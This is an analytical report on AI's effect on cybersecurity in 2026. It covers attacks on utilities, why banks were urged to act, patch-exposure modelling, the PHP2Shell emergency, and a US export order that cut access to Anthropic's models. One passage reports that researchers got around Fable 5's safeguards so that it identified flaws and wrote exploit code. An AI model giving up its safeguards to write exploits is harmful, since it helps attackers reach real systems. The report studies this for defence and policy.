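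Other attackers have already caused physical harm. In the six months to October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. The incidents show that attackers can get past all the obstacles at some plants, so a tool that speeds up the earlier steps is more worrying.

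### Why the financial authorities moved first

Finance ministries and central banks were the first to act when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within hours, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered financial executives to warn them about the model's capabilities. The Bank of Canada called in major lenders the next day. Later that month, India's finance minister met banks to discuss the threat, and participants at a meeting hosted by Japan's Financial Services Agency agreed to set up a working group. Several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, began testing Mythos at the American officials' urging.

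The officials' immediate concern was attacks on banks, and the way banks operate explains their haste. A bank's service consists of records and payments on ordinary computers, not physical equipment such as pumps on a separate network, so an intruder who controls those computers can stop the service directly. Staff can't replace the computers by processing millions of card payments by hand.

Banks also depend on one another from hour to hour. If one large bank can't send payments, the banks expecting that money may run short and delay their own. Customers who can't see their balances may start withdrawing money from healthy banks too. A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but a loan can't repair altered records. Altered records could be worse than a shutdown, since a bank can't safely reopen until it knows who owns what.

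How well a sector was organised probably mattered as much as the danger it faced. A few large banks handle much of a country's finance, and their supervisors can summon them at a day's notice. The Bank of England already had a group of financial firms and authorities working on resilience, and scheduled a discussion of Mythos there. No minister could gather a country's small water utilities so quickly. Access to the model followed a similar order. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and health care were not well represented among its first 50 or so partners, and in June it extended the programme to more organisations in those sectors.

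### Why most failures stay small

One argument against the national-emergency scenario is that most failures in real attacks are local and recoverable. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and found that most used familiar methods such as phishing and ransomware. Only a handful reached machinery. Kaspersky's researchers described many modern attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Even the Israeli food producer, whose attacker understood the refrigeration equipment and destroyed it, rebuilt it in less than a week.

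Differences between sites also limit how far an attack can spread. Two waterworks may have the same controllers but different pumps, pipes and settings, so a command that floods one may do nothing at the other. Even if every plant has the same software flaw, an attacker still needs a separate plan for each one.

Dividing utilities among different products makes emergencies smaller but more frequent. If the thousand utilities divide evenly among ten unrelated products, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of failing at all its users, an average of ten utilities still fail each year. At least one product fails in about one year in ten, rather than one in a hundred with a single product, but the failure usually takes down only a hundred utilities. The country also has ten products to maintain, and they may be less independent than they look. For example, the Copy Fail flaw in Linux reached Siemens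 controllers because those controllers use Linux too.

AI weakens the part of the objection that relies on attackers' lack of time. An agent can read the manuals for each plant and draw up a separate plan, which few human groups would have the patience to do a thousand times. The agent may get the engineering wrong, as the plans in the Frenos test sometimes did, but even a failed attack may interrupt a service because, as Sabin points out, unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment.

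Past recoveries are also a poor guide to how quickly plants would recover if many failed at once. The Israeli plant's replacement compressors did not match the originals, so engineers had to rework the whole system around them. That took most of a week, even though only one plant needed the parts and engineers. If a hundred plants needed them on the same day, most would have to wait.

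## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders: the time between a flaw and its repair

A flaw in shared software is most dangerous when attackers have a working exploit and many organisations have not yet installed the repair. AI can speed up both the attack and the repair, and its effect on security depends on which it speeds up more. Scholars discuss this as the offence–defence balance, which compares the cost of attacking with the cost of preventing or limiting attacks, for given attackers and defenders.

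In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued that computer networks do not favour attackers or defenders in general, because costs depend on the skills and organisation of the two sides involved. Slayton's main example was Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran, but both sides probably valued the outcome so highly that the cost hardly influenced their decisions. By the same reasoning, one AI model could help Microsoft defend itself against a criminal gang and help that gang attack a town council with an old web server.

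### The case for each side

The argument that AI favours attackers has three premises: flaws have become easy to find, exploits follow within hours, and repairs still take weeks or months. If all three are true, attackers will have more usable flaws to choose from at any given time.

It is well established that AI makes flaws easier to find, but this helps defenders too. Goldstein, a security researcher at Vanderbilt University, argues in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* that attackers benefit more, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to find them all. That fairly describes a web server with no other protection, but it fits a browser less well, because an attacker usually has to chain several flaws together. The supplier also has an advantage of scale, because one repair protects every customer who installs it.

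According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, AI models can now produce exploits in hours that used to take an experienced professional weeks or months. Repair has not sped up as much because it involves more than writing new code. Someone has to confirm the flaw, choose a fix that doesn't break other programs and test it, and then every user has to install it.

One argument that AI favours defenders is that developers can have a model search new code for flaws before anyone else sees it. A flaw removed before release never needs a patch. This advantage is smaller for open-source projects, whose code attackers can often read as it is written, and it doesn't apply to old code already on millions of machines. AI also adds flawed code. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little programming skill now create software with AI, and that some of it ends up in company systems.

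Defenders also have a precedent in fuzzing, which tests software with random inputs, as Google's OSS-Fuzz service does. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as some people feared when the tools first came into wide use, but they also became a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to follow the same course after a difficult transition. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer produces only a crash, which an attacker then needed weeks of skilled work to exploit, while a model can also write the exploit.

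### What faster exploits do to exposure

The sooner an exploit appears after a patch, the more machines are still exposed. As a simple model, suppose a supplier releases a patch on day 0, the number of unpatched machines halves every *h* days, and a working exploit appears on day *t*. The share of machines still exposed on day *t* is 2^(−t/h). If *h* is 30, half the machines are still unpatched when an exploit takes 30 days to appear, and 98 per cent are when it takes one day.

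Attackers can keep using the exploit after day *t*, so the total exposure is the unpatched share added up over all the days that follow. This equals (h / ln 2) × 2^(−t/h), where ln 2 is about 0.693, and gives the average number of days a machine spends exposed to a working exploit.

| Unpatched machines halve every | Exploit appears on | Share exposed that day | Total exposure (machine-days per machine) |
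|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | day 30 | 50% | 21.6 |
| 30 days | day 1 | 98% | 42.3 |
| 7 days | day 1 | 91% | 9.1 |

Bringing the exploit forward from day 30 to day 1 roughly doubles exposure. Attackers gain very little by working faster than that, since even an exploit that appears at the same time as the patch raises exposure only to 43.3. How quickly users install the patch then matters far more. If the halving time drops from 30 days to a week, exposure falls by more than three quarters, even with an exploit on day 1. To bring exposure back to the original 21.6, the halving time would have to fall to about 16 days.

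The model starts when the patch comes out, so it leaves out zero-days. If attackers have an exploit four days before the patch, every machine is exposed for those four days as well. In the model, everyone also installs the patch eventually. If a fifth of machines never get it and the rest follow the one-week pattern in the table, exposure over the first 90 days is about 25 machine-days per machine instead of 9.1, and the machines that never get the patch account for most of it.

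The model may overstate the danger, because real exploits can fail and owners can protect an unpatched machine with a firewall or switch it off. It may also understate the danger, because it follows one flaw at a time. When hundreds of patches arrive together, the same few people have to install them all, so each one takes longer. An intelligence service that wants to enter one ministry cares only about when that ministry patches, not the average.

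### Where repairs stall

The halving time measures only the last stage of repair, which cannot begin until someone has written a patch. Anthropic's search of open-source software gives the best public view of the earlier stages. By 22 May 2026, according to figures on a public mailing list, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled to nearly 4,500. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day.

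The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), but the May figure may still include some.

Many findings are delayed before they reach a maintainer. By November, most candidates had not had an outside review. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

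Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports sent, so the largest delay comes between reading a report and releasing a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes maintainers who were severely short of time, some of whom asked the company to slow down so that they could design patches. Maintainers were also sorting through many low-quality bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

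In May, Anthropic could partly attribute the low number of patches to the fact that most reports were still within the 90-day deadline. By November, all the reports it had sent before 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60 per cent of the reports would still have had no known patch. Some of the remaining reports were probably false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without outside review, at the maintainers' request. Maintainers also fix some bugs without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes.

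The repair rate was not much higher for serious flaws. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported as high or critical. The company puts the average repair time for such a flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only repaired flaws.

Repair goes much faster when organisations fix their own code. Customers of the tool Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 in its first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to open-source repairs usually depending on volunteers and going through coordinated disclosure. Large suppliers have sped up as well. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier, and that one Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11. The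 assumption that repair is slow therefore holds less well for suppliers with many paid engineers than for volunteer projects, although the suppliers' customers still have to install the fixes.

### More reported flaws, about as many exploited ones

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the flaws that receive a CVE number and become public each month.

| Month | All published flaws | High or critical |
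|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3,009 | 1,245 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 7,045 |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

November 2025 was an unusually quiet month, but the count in November 2026 was still about four times the monthly average for the last three months of 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 published flaws were running more than 46 per cent above the original forecast by FIRST, an association of security response teams, which had by then revised its forecast for the full year to about 66,000. By Epoch AI's count, the total passed that figure in September.

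In October VulnCheck reported a doubling from the year before. This agrees with Epoch AI's table, although it sounds like much slower growth, because the table lists almost exactly twice as many flaws for the first nine months of 2026 as for the same months of 2025. Growth levelled off in November, but one month is too short to show that the surge is ending.

These figures are a better measure of how much work defenders have to do than of how much worse software has become. A published flaw is one that somebody has found and often fixed, so the count partly reflects successful defence. It also depends on reporting habits. In 2024, for example, the Linux project began giving CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes.

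Exploitation has grown much more slowly than the number of published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), found evidence that attackers had begun exploiting 495 flaws in the first half of the year, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that Garrity traced, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the impact so far has been "real but modest".

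One of Garrity's figures suggests the opposite. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. If a patch comes out on the day of publication and the halving time is 30 days, that change raises exposure in the model from 2.7 to 6.8 machine-days per machine. The times also vary widely around the median, and attackers were already using almost a quarter of the 495 flaws by the day of publication.

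The data end in June 2026, before the steepest rise in published flaws and before the strongest models were widely available. Evidence of an attack also often appears months after the flaw is published. Garrity's figures therefore count against the claim that attackers had already gained a large advantage by mid-2026, but provide little evidence about the months since.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 two flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, strained the whole repair process. According to the fullest account, @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026, in Japanese), the PHP project had an outside firm audit its security in 2024. While fixing what the audit had found, a developer noticed that PHP could behave wrongly when it ran out of memory. Nobody knew a way to exploit this. Each proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing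 websites or forcing the makers of add-ons to change their code. The developers did not reach a consensus and let the work stall.

At the PHP Foundation's request, the security company Calif began a new audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. On 11 August a Calif researcher privately reported a way to take control of a server through a weakness in PHP, and OpenAI's researchers reported the same weakness that day. The security company Wiz found another way to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI found one more on 18 September. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes the consultant Daniel Card as saying that a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Several teams found the weakness within six weeks, so an attacker with similar tools might have found it too.

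The repair took 71 days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed the complexity of the task, which required major changes to the core of PHP. The project planned to publish the patches on 22 October, but the secret got out before then. Most of the times below come from *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that filters traffic to websites. The title is the nickname for the two flaws.

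| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread on forums, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP warns its users and moves the release forward to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake; copies spread after it deletes the video |
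| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes packages containing the fix, over six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

Chainguard's mistake let attackers study the fix before most users could install it. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, reported thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night (Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*).

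The US National Security Agency and the UK's NCSC advised organisations that could not patch immediately to take their sites offline. Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and the Czech Republic took down some government sites, as did London's Metropolitan Police. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis closed its public database of economic statistics. Australia's cyber security agency shut the website that carried its advice, and Japan's prime minister posted a warning to prepare for the update. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug impacting wide swaths* (2026) noted two days later that some sites might still be down because their owners were waiting for a patch or testing one.

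An offline site is safe from the exploit, but its users lose the service just as they would in a successful attack. Here the owners chose the outages and could end them, but fear of one flaw still interrupted public services in several countries on the same day.

### How many attacks succeeded

Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws on an Amazon decoy before the patch, but there is no evidence that the attempt worked. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) dates the start of exploitation to 17 October, the day of that attempt. This seems to contradict Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026), which quotes PHP Foundation director Elizabeth Barron as saying that nobody had reported exploitation before the patch. The attempt is still worrying because somebody apparently knew of the flaws early,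 and Amazon could not tell how they had found out.

Counts of attempted attacks are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Fastly recorded about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws in a day and a half, and about a third of these requests carried labels describing them as defensive checks. Two patterns shared as signs of the attack matched an older, unrelated attack in more than 98 per cent of cases. Successful attacks are also easy to miss. A company such as Fastly sees the request but not its effect on the server, where a break-in and a failed attempt can both look like a crash.

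Later reports differ mainly because they were written at different times and counted different things. On 22 October the security firm Hunt.io believed that the criminals it tracked still had no working tool, although Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had heard of some break-ins. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* then reported the first confirmed success, against decoy servers set up by the researcher Adel Karimi. Goldstein wrote that attackers had broken into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, but named no victims. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Attackers did break into real systems, but there is no evidence of the mass exploitation that governments had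 feared.

The emergency response probably prevented some attacks, and the flaws were also hard to exploit. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that a reliable attack has to get past memory randomisation, a defence the Linux kernel also uses. Most of the exploits posted online, many of them written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems. Perkal expected them to improve.

### Whether AI-found flaws are hard to use

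Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, told Reuters that the flaws AI models find tend to be exotic bugs that attackers would struggle to exploit. If he is right, the danger is much smaller than the number of published flaws would suggest, and defenders could safely fix many of them later.

The PHP attacks partly support Stenberg's view, but Garrity's data fit it less well. If AI-found flaws were unusually hard to exploit, attackers should use a smaller share of them than of other flaws, but the two shares were almost the same. The comparison is weak because it includes only 14 cases and many of the AI-found flaws were too recent for attacks on them to have come to light. Stenberg's experience may also be unrepresentative. People and tools have examined curl so thoroughly that its remaining bugs are probably obscure, while less-examined software may still contain simple ones.

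A flaw can also become easier to exploit. PHP's developers gave the memory problem low priority in 2024 because they knew of no attack, but Calif later found one within two weeks of starting its audit. In November PHP released patches for another 18 numbered flaws. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* describes one of them, which lets an attacker take over a server, as relatively easy to exploit.

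Stenberg's argument is also more reassuring about ordinary crime than about espionage, because an unreliable exploit will put off a criminal with easier targets but not an intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's mail.

### Defenders who cannot keep up

Barron is the only full-time employee of the PHP Foundation, which otherwise relies on 14 mostly part-time contractors. Between July and the October emergency, the project published 15 numbered flaws and handled more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. It has called the delay since 2024 a structural failure, caused by both a lack of resources and the way its security team made decisions. More money would help with the lack of resources, but the project also had to change how it settles disagreements over a fix.

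Many PHP users were also unprepared. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), the security team made an exception for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, providing minimal fixes for people able to build PHP from its source code. These fixes did not cover version 5, which about 7.7 per cent of PHP sites used. Customers on shared servers had to wait for their hosting company. Many teams also struggled to confirm that a patch had worked, because the version number a server reported was unreliable. Users who completed this work in October had to repeat it in November.

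AI could help large, rich organisations defend themselves while leaving small, poor ones more exposed to attack. Companies such as Microsoft can search their own code and pay engineers to fix what they find. A small hospital or a local water company receives the resulting stream of patches but has no extra staff to install them. Attackers used to ignore many small organisations because breaking in took more effort than it was worth, but cheap AI-run attacks weaken that protection.

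Small organisations can, however, leave some of this work to their service providers. Cloudflare had protections against the PHP flaws in place hours before the public announcement, and a council whose website runs on a well-managed service may get a patch sooner than a larger council that neglects its own servers. The drawback is greater dependence on the same few providers.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the PHP repair too slow and manual for the number of flaws he expects in the coming months. According to Mother Jones, he suggested that governments may have to monitor infrastructure across the internet, and perhaps repair flaws on other people's servers themselves. Government repairs would reach servers whose owners never update them. But officials would be changing systems they don't run and may not understand, and a faulty update could interrupt the services those systems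 provide. Public funding for repairs would be less intrusive, but it wouldn't protect servers whose owners ignore every patch.

Prince expects a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling", followed by much cleaner software. Open-source projects are still far from that point. By Anthropic's figures, there were more than six new reports for every new patch between May and November. Large suppliers may reach it much sooner, but organisations that still run PHP 5, whose support ended in 2018, may never reach it.

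## Access to the strongest models as a tool of state power

Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws only if they can get a capable model. In most countries that depends on a foreign company and on the government that regulates it. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general problem as "weaponized interdependence", in which a state that controls a hub of the world economy puts pressure on others by cutting them off from it (the chokepoint effect) or watching what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Their examples were bank messaging and internet infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier models now fit the same pattern, and that the United States closed such a chokepoint in June 2026.

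### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

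At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

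The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable and that the company had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

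Anthropic then tried the task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight could produce the same exploit code. If so, the shutdown did not prevent attackers from getting that code. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials had some reason to worry that a safeguard that had failed on a minor request would also fail on a serious one.

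On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

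Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July with a new filter. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Many Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, had to wait longer for Mythos 5. The licence requirement no longer applied, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when they would regain access.

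### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department often tells individual companies by letter that they need a licence. It has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. Its letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

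Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied that regulation to Canadians and Germans as well.

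It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access could still count as an export because a rival could copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The essay finds this argument weak, because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form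 of a program even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein sets out a more promising argument for the government. An answer that helps someone build equipment or software for a cyber attack might itself be controlled technology, and the user certainly receives the answer. But the letter restricted two whole models, and most of their answers have nothing to do with attacks.

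An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later based on a new evaluation of the risks. The department has therefore not conceded that it exceeded its powers, and it could use the same kind of letter again.

### How well the theory fits

The June order closely matches the chokepoint effect. A letter to one company cut off users on every cloud platform that offered the models, because the legal duty fell on the supplier. By the end of the month, the government was also choosing who could regain access. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls the result a de facto licensing regime, in which US authorities decide which models are released generally, which stay banned and which are limited to approved users.

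The comparison with bank messaging is weaker in one respect, because a model's users don't depend on each other. A bank that leaves the messaging system other banks use loses contact with them. A hospital that checks its software with a model gains nothing from other hospitals using the same one, so it can switch to a rival product without persuading them to follow. A state that repeatedly cuts off access to models is therefore likely to lose this leverage sooner than one that does the same with bank messaging.

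Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, objects to calling the episode a "kill switch" against Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that the order may have reflected a real security concern or a misguided response to one, but was not aimed at allies. The order followed a report about a specific weakness and Americans lost access too, which supports his reading. But a European ministry that relied on Fable lost it whatever Washington intended, and a government that wants to coerce an ally now knows that such an order works.

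The panopticon effect has attracted less attention. A model's provider receives whatever its users send, which for a defender may include the source code of the systems it is checking. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop misuse, and after the dispute it promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns. Such monitoring helps defenders, and it is how the company caught the espionage group GTG-1002. There is no evidence that US officials read the prompts of allied governments. Still, a ministry that uses a foreign model to search its code for flaws also gives the provider a list of its weaknesses, which would interest any intelligence service.

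### Allies, rivals and countries outside the programme

Access was unequal before the June order. The early Glasswing members listed in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) are large American companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, joined later. The list includes no institution from India or Japan, although Mythos had alarmed finance officials in both countries. Some European banks could not get Mythos either, and the French developer Mistral AI began building an alternative. On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

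At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. US officials were almost certain that Beijing had approved the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any government connection.

After the June order, some early testers such as Cisco and Dragos kept the older preview model, while ENISA lost its access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the letter. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes talks about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. In The National's *G7 pitches trusted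 partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to mutual interest because Europe and America use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems. Those financial links give the US a stake in European security, since an insecure bank in Frankfurt can cause losses in New York.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries may turn to Chinese models, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Neither gives figures for how many have switched.

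The complaint continued after the controls ended. In November the US congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that Washington should never have withheld Mythos from Australia, Britain and its other partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. By then Fable had been back on general sale for months, but Mythos was still available only to approved organisations. At the start of December Anthropic made its latest version, Mythos 5.2, available on a government cloud service to US public-sector security teams that pass its checks. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) adds that approved customers can use it there for work covered by US arms-export rules.

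No African government, network operator or university was in the programme when Gorsky wrote in June. Access alone would help many of them only a little, because they also need people to run the model and fix the flaws it finds. Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals by the latest national estimate, from 2023, and the United States had 482,985. African networks also depend heavily on Chinese equipment. Huawei built an estimated 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks, and Chinese suppliers are among the firms least likely to get an American model to check their own code.

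### Whether dependence makes a country less safe

One could argue from these events that relying on foreign models creates a security risk for a country, because frontier models materially help defence, few states produce them, a producer state can cut access quickly, and the substitutes are weaker. Each of these claims is partly right.

There is good evidence that the models help. Some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that previously took a larger team months. But these are the participants' own figures, and unwire.hk notes that Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

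The best objection is that most successful intrusions still exploit poor basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, although they also warn against dependence. They think a poorer state almost certainly gains more security today from a pound spent on basic defences than from one spent on training a model. Countries without access to the strongest models also benefit from repairs made with them. When Mozilla uses Mythos to help fix Firefox, a ministry in Nairobi gets the same update as one in Washington. A country without access loses most in software that nobody else checks, such as its own tax system.

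All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China, which supports the claim that production is concentrated. But the producers also depend on other countries. The most advanced chips are made in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. This gives some dependent states leverage, although most countries make nothing comparable that they could withhold. The leverage also works slowly. A ban on new chipmaking machines would take months or years to affect American models, while Lutnick's letter took effect within hours.

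June 2026 showed that a producer state can act quickly, but it may have been an aberration. The government reversed course within three weeks, and few national defences would collapse in that time. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Timing also matters more than the length of the interruption. A country that lost access to its models for 18 days from 20 October would have been without them during the first and busiest weeks of attacks on PHP.

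The claim about substitutes is the hardest to settle because it depends on the task. In a test by the British and American AI institutes in July, the best open-weight model could not exploit any of 41 browser-engine bugs to run code of its choice, while the strongest closed models exploited about 20 on average. Much defensive work is less demanding, and a weaker model can sort logs, decide which patches are urgent and review ordinary code.

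The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that if other models offer the same capability, a restriction gains no security and pushes users towards models that no US authority can patch, monitor or switch off. A producer state therefore has more reason to restrict its models when substitutes are poor, which is also when everyone else has more reason to worry about depending on them.

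Attackers can use capable models without permission, through stolen accounts, by getting around safeguards or by running an open-weight model. A country could therefore lose the strongest models for defence while facing attackers who still have something nearly as good. This loss would matter much more to a country with sound basic security, whose remaining flaws are hard to find, than to one that leaves its servers unpatched.

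### Satellites, codes and Cold War machinery

Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The case suggests that allies will pay heavily for independence even if nobody has cut them off.

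The function of satellite navigation, however, changes little from decade to decade, so Europe could catch up and keep pace. A rival AI model falls behind within months unless its owner keeps investing. GPS satellites also broadcast to everyone without identifying who receives the signal, whereas a model's provider can identify its customers and refuse service to one of them.

American controls on encryption in the 1990s are the usual example of failed export controls. The government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and officials had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls also cannot stop frontier AI models from spreading. The analogy works for open-weight models but not for closed ones. An encryption method fits in a short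 program that runs on any computer, while Fable's parameters stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that export rules assume a separate transfer of an identifiable item, whereas a model is a service that people can use at any time.

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their limits on technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. The allies helped run COCOM, whereas the June order was unilateral and shut them out. An American rule of January 2025 was closer to COCOM, because it gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and placed export controls on the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. Another difference between COCOM and the June order is that COCOM controlled machines and blueprints. A machine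 already in Moscow kept working after a ban, but users cannot stockpile access to an online service.

### What dependent states can do

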